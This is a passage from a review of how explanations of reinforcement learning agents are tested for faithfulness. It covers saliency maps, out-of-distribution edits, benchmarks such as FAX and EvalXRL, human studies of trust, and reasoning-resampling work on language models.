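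The third interpretation was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to be highlighted more when they were close. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on the highlighting.

None of the three interpretations held up as stated, although the one about the score was partly right. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and then testing these by experiment. The trials involved two games and one type of agent, so they don't establish how often such interpretations fail. Later Pong experiments by Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that saliency maps can mislead, because the maps looked sensible for agents that failed once the opponent's paddle stopped being informative.

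Researchers have since used the maps more systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how the maps change during training. It also describes earlier work in which Atari agents' maps became more similar to records of where human players look as the agents improved. This similarity makes a map more plausible, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful.

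Researchers still need a complex system whose workings are fully known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose the Atari console. They rebuilt it so that analysts can calculate gradients through it, and its memory and screens match those of a reference emulator in all 64 games they tested. An analyst could check, for example, whether a method correctly traces a change on the screen back to the joystick. They show that gradient-based methods can work on the console, but do not yet compare the accuracy of different methods. Also, only the console's workings are known, not the agent's, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a trained network.

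### States the agent never meets

Blurring part of a screen can create an image that the game would never produce. The same problem affects lists of features. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in normal play, and consider three policies:

$$a = x_1, \qquad a = x_2, \qquad a = 100x_1 - 99x_2$$

All three policies choose the same action in every state the agent meets. If the analyst raises x₁ by 0.1 and leaves x₂ alone, their actions change by 0.1, 0 and 10 respectively. These measurements are accurate, and they matter if a sensor might fail. But they reveal little about normal behaviour, because all three actions change by 0.1 when both features rise by 0.1.

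One remedy is to replace a feature's value with one that fits the rest of the state. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that researchers have turned to realistic replacements because filling in a fixed value can distort tests of saliency maps. The analyst then needs a good model of which values occur together, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation. Realistic replacements also can't separate features that always agree, since no realistic state differs only in x₁. For the same reason, the conditional Shapley values in the three-feature example gave credit to a feature that the policy ignored.

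Changing the simulator, as Atrey and colleagues did, can separate such features and still produce a coherent scene. But someone has to build a simulator with an editable state, and a coherent scene may still be unlike anything in training, such as Pong with an invisible opponent. Some edits also change more than the analyst intended. For instance, moving the agent changes its distance from every enemy. If the agent has memory, repeated edits may also affect what it remembers.

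Kekić and colleagues avoid impossible states differently, by making small random shifts to the agent's actions. The environment determines the result of each shifted action, so every later state is possible. Detecting small effects takes a huge number of episodes, however. Small shifts also can't show how the agent would respond to a large change, and shifting actions does not isolate the effect of a single state feature.

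The best remedy depends on the use. Realistic replacements or small shifts seem safest for predicting ordinary behaviour. Looking for a hidden shortcut requires breaking a correlation that held throughout training, so the test inputs must differ somewhat from those seen in training. The analyst can then try several ways of breaking the correlation, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong.

### Tests that an explanation could fail

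A planted shortcut is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer. In a 2021 study, Olson and colleagues hid the pixels showing the ship's position from an agent that played Space Invaders, then showed non-experts altered game states that would have changed the agent's action. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that seeing these states raised the share who identified the flaw from 57 to 90 percent. But a single planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Recovering known causes from artificial data, as Kekić and colleagues did, may also be easier than recovering them from real data if the artificial data satisfy all the method's assumptions.

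An analyst can also use the explanation to predict what the policy will do in an altered state, then run the policy to check. This works even when nobody knows the right explanation. Claims about what would have happened in a past episode are harder to refute, because without a simulator the data may fit several answers. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for predicting behaviour in altered states, based on the open-world survival game Crafter. They trained one policy to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters.

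The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model reads an explanation and writes five predictions, each stating a change to the state and the action that should follow. Running the policy shows whether each prediction is right. The table gives average results on scales from 0 to 1.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
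|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools in planned steps | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Planned steps, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Planned steps, then a test of each doubtful claim | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

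The last row is Kim and colleagues' own method, FAX, which splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. For instance, if the draft attributes a decision to a lack of iron, FAX can change the amount of iron and check whether the action changes. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the tests. The fluency scores show that good prose is weak evidence of faithfulness.

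The result still calls for some caution, partly because FAX checks its claims by editing states, which is also how the benchmark scores them. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the planned version without tests, and Kim and colleagues did not give the other methods the same number of extra queries to the policy. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. Even with FAX, more than half of the predicted actions were wrong.

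### Strong baselines and repeated training

A person or a language model can sometimes predict a policy well without any explanation, using only general knowledge of the task. Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on classifiers trained on three well-known datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. The language model probably drew on general knowledge of what usually predicts diabetes or reoffending. After the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while FAX scored 0.71.

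Rachum and colleagues describe several discouraging results for language models. In ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark, no explanation method did better than having no explanation. In Pando, a 2026 benchmark, most methods that look inside a model did no better than prompting it within the same budget. In AuditBench, from 2026, tools that performed well by themselves often failed to help an AI agent investigate another model.

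Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to include a strong baseline in EvalXRL, a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents. They will break an agent, for example by giving too little weight to future rewards or by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. A language model will then try to repair the agent using one explanation method, and the score will be the repaired agent's performance. For comparison, the same model will try the repair without any explanation method, and then with only a description of the fault. So far they have published only the design. The benchmark will measure usefulness, so a faithful explanation could score badly if the model can find the fault just as easily by reading the code.

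Explanations of the same policy should also agree when they are repeated with fresh samples. They need not agree across policies trained with different random seeds, because those policies may behave differently for different reasons. One training run might produce a gridworld policy that follows the ice, and another a policy that follows the floor's colour. A faithful method should detect the difference, and the average of the two explanations would describe neither policy. Kim and colleagues calculate their ranges by repeating the explanation three times, so the ranges measure only the variation from resampling. Any claim about what a training algorithm tends to produce requires several separately trained policies.

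### What human studies can show

Human studies can show whether people understand an explanation and can use it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 participants and four Ms. Pacman agents. Each agent had learned a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game state and an explanation, then chose which goal the agent was pursuing.

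| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% |

With 400 answers per method, the saliency maps' result is consistent with guessing. The forecasts did well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. The most helpful explanation was a recording of behaviour, which contains no causal claims. Causal explanations should have to be more helpful than such a recording, but none of the four methods in the study used a causal graph.

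Participants' ratings of their own understanding and confidence were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as for the videos (3.56), although they answered far fewer questions correctly with the descriptions. When they felt very confident about an answer based on a next-action description, they were right only 21 percent of the time. This is a good reason not to treat ratings of trust or understanding as evidence of faithfulness, including the ratings from the eight experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

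Explanations may also raise trust in an agent that doesn't deserve it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 70 participants and agents that failed to make coffee, or made it inefficiently, in a modified version of Crafter. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt. One group also saw explanations, which were generated images of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. This group identified the cause of the problem 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the others. It also reported significantly more trust in the agents, although they had performed badly in every scenario.

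This was not necessarily misplaced trust in the agents. One questionnaire item asked whether participants were wary of "the tool", which some may have taken to mean the error report, and it would be sensible to trust a helpful report on a bad agent.

Outside reinforcement learning, evidence is mixed on whether explanations increase people's trust in AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence and relied on the AI too much. But *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations did not increase trust after controlling for whether the plans were correct. For reinforcement learning agents, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found that images of altered game states helped people understand the agents' strategies but did not make their trust more accurate.

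Measuring what people do may be more informative than asking how they feel. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent feedback and then saw examples of how its behaviour had changed. Those who saw examples chosen for their contrast were about as satisfied as those who saw random examples, but they handed over control to the agent more often. A study could test whether such reliance is justified by giving people a good agent and a faulty one, each with a faithful explanation, an unfaithful one or none, and recording when they let the agent act.

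### How large the tested agents are

Most of the agents in these tests are small. The survey's stability experiment used tasks with four and eight features, and the agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* were standard networks for Atari games. The coffee-making agent was larger, with two world models of 25 million parameters each, but its world was a 15 × 15 grid. EvalXRL's planned tasks include a 6 × 6 grid. Small tasks let researchers know the right answer, but they are a poor test of whether a method still works with thousands of features and no obvious way to edit them.

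Analysts have also intervened on language models, which are much larger policies. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from May 2025. Such methods edit text, so they do not show that causal graphs or feature scores would work at that scale. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies language models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. It compares the decisions a model makes after its full reasoning, after shortened reasoning and after neutral filler text. If the model makes the same decision after filler as after its full reasoning, the content of the reasoning probably didn't determine the decision.

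*Why2Speak* also trains models to depend more on their reasoning. A correct decision earns a reward of 1, or 1.3 if completing the reasoning changed the decision. This encourages the model to reach its decision later, but the bonus doesn't depend on whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones. To investigate that separately, the paper compares the type of intervention described in the model's text with the type detectable in its internal activity.
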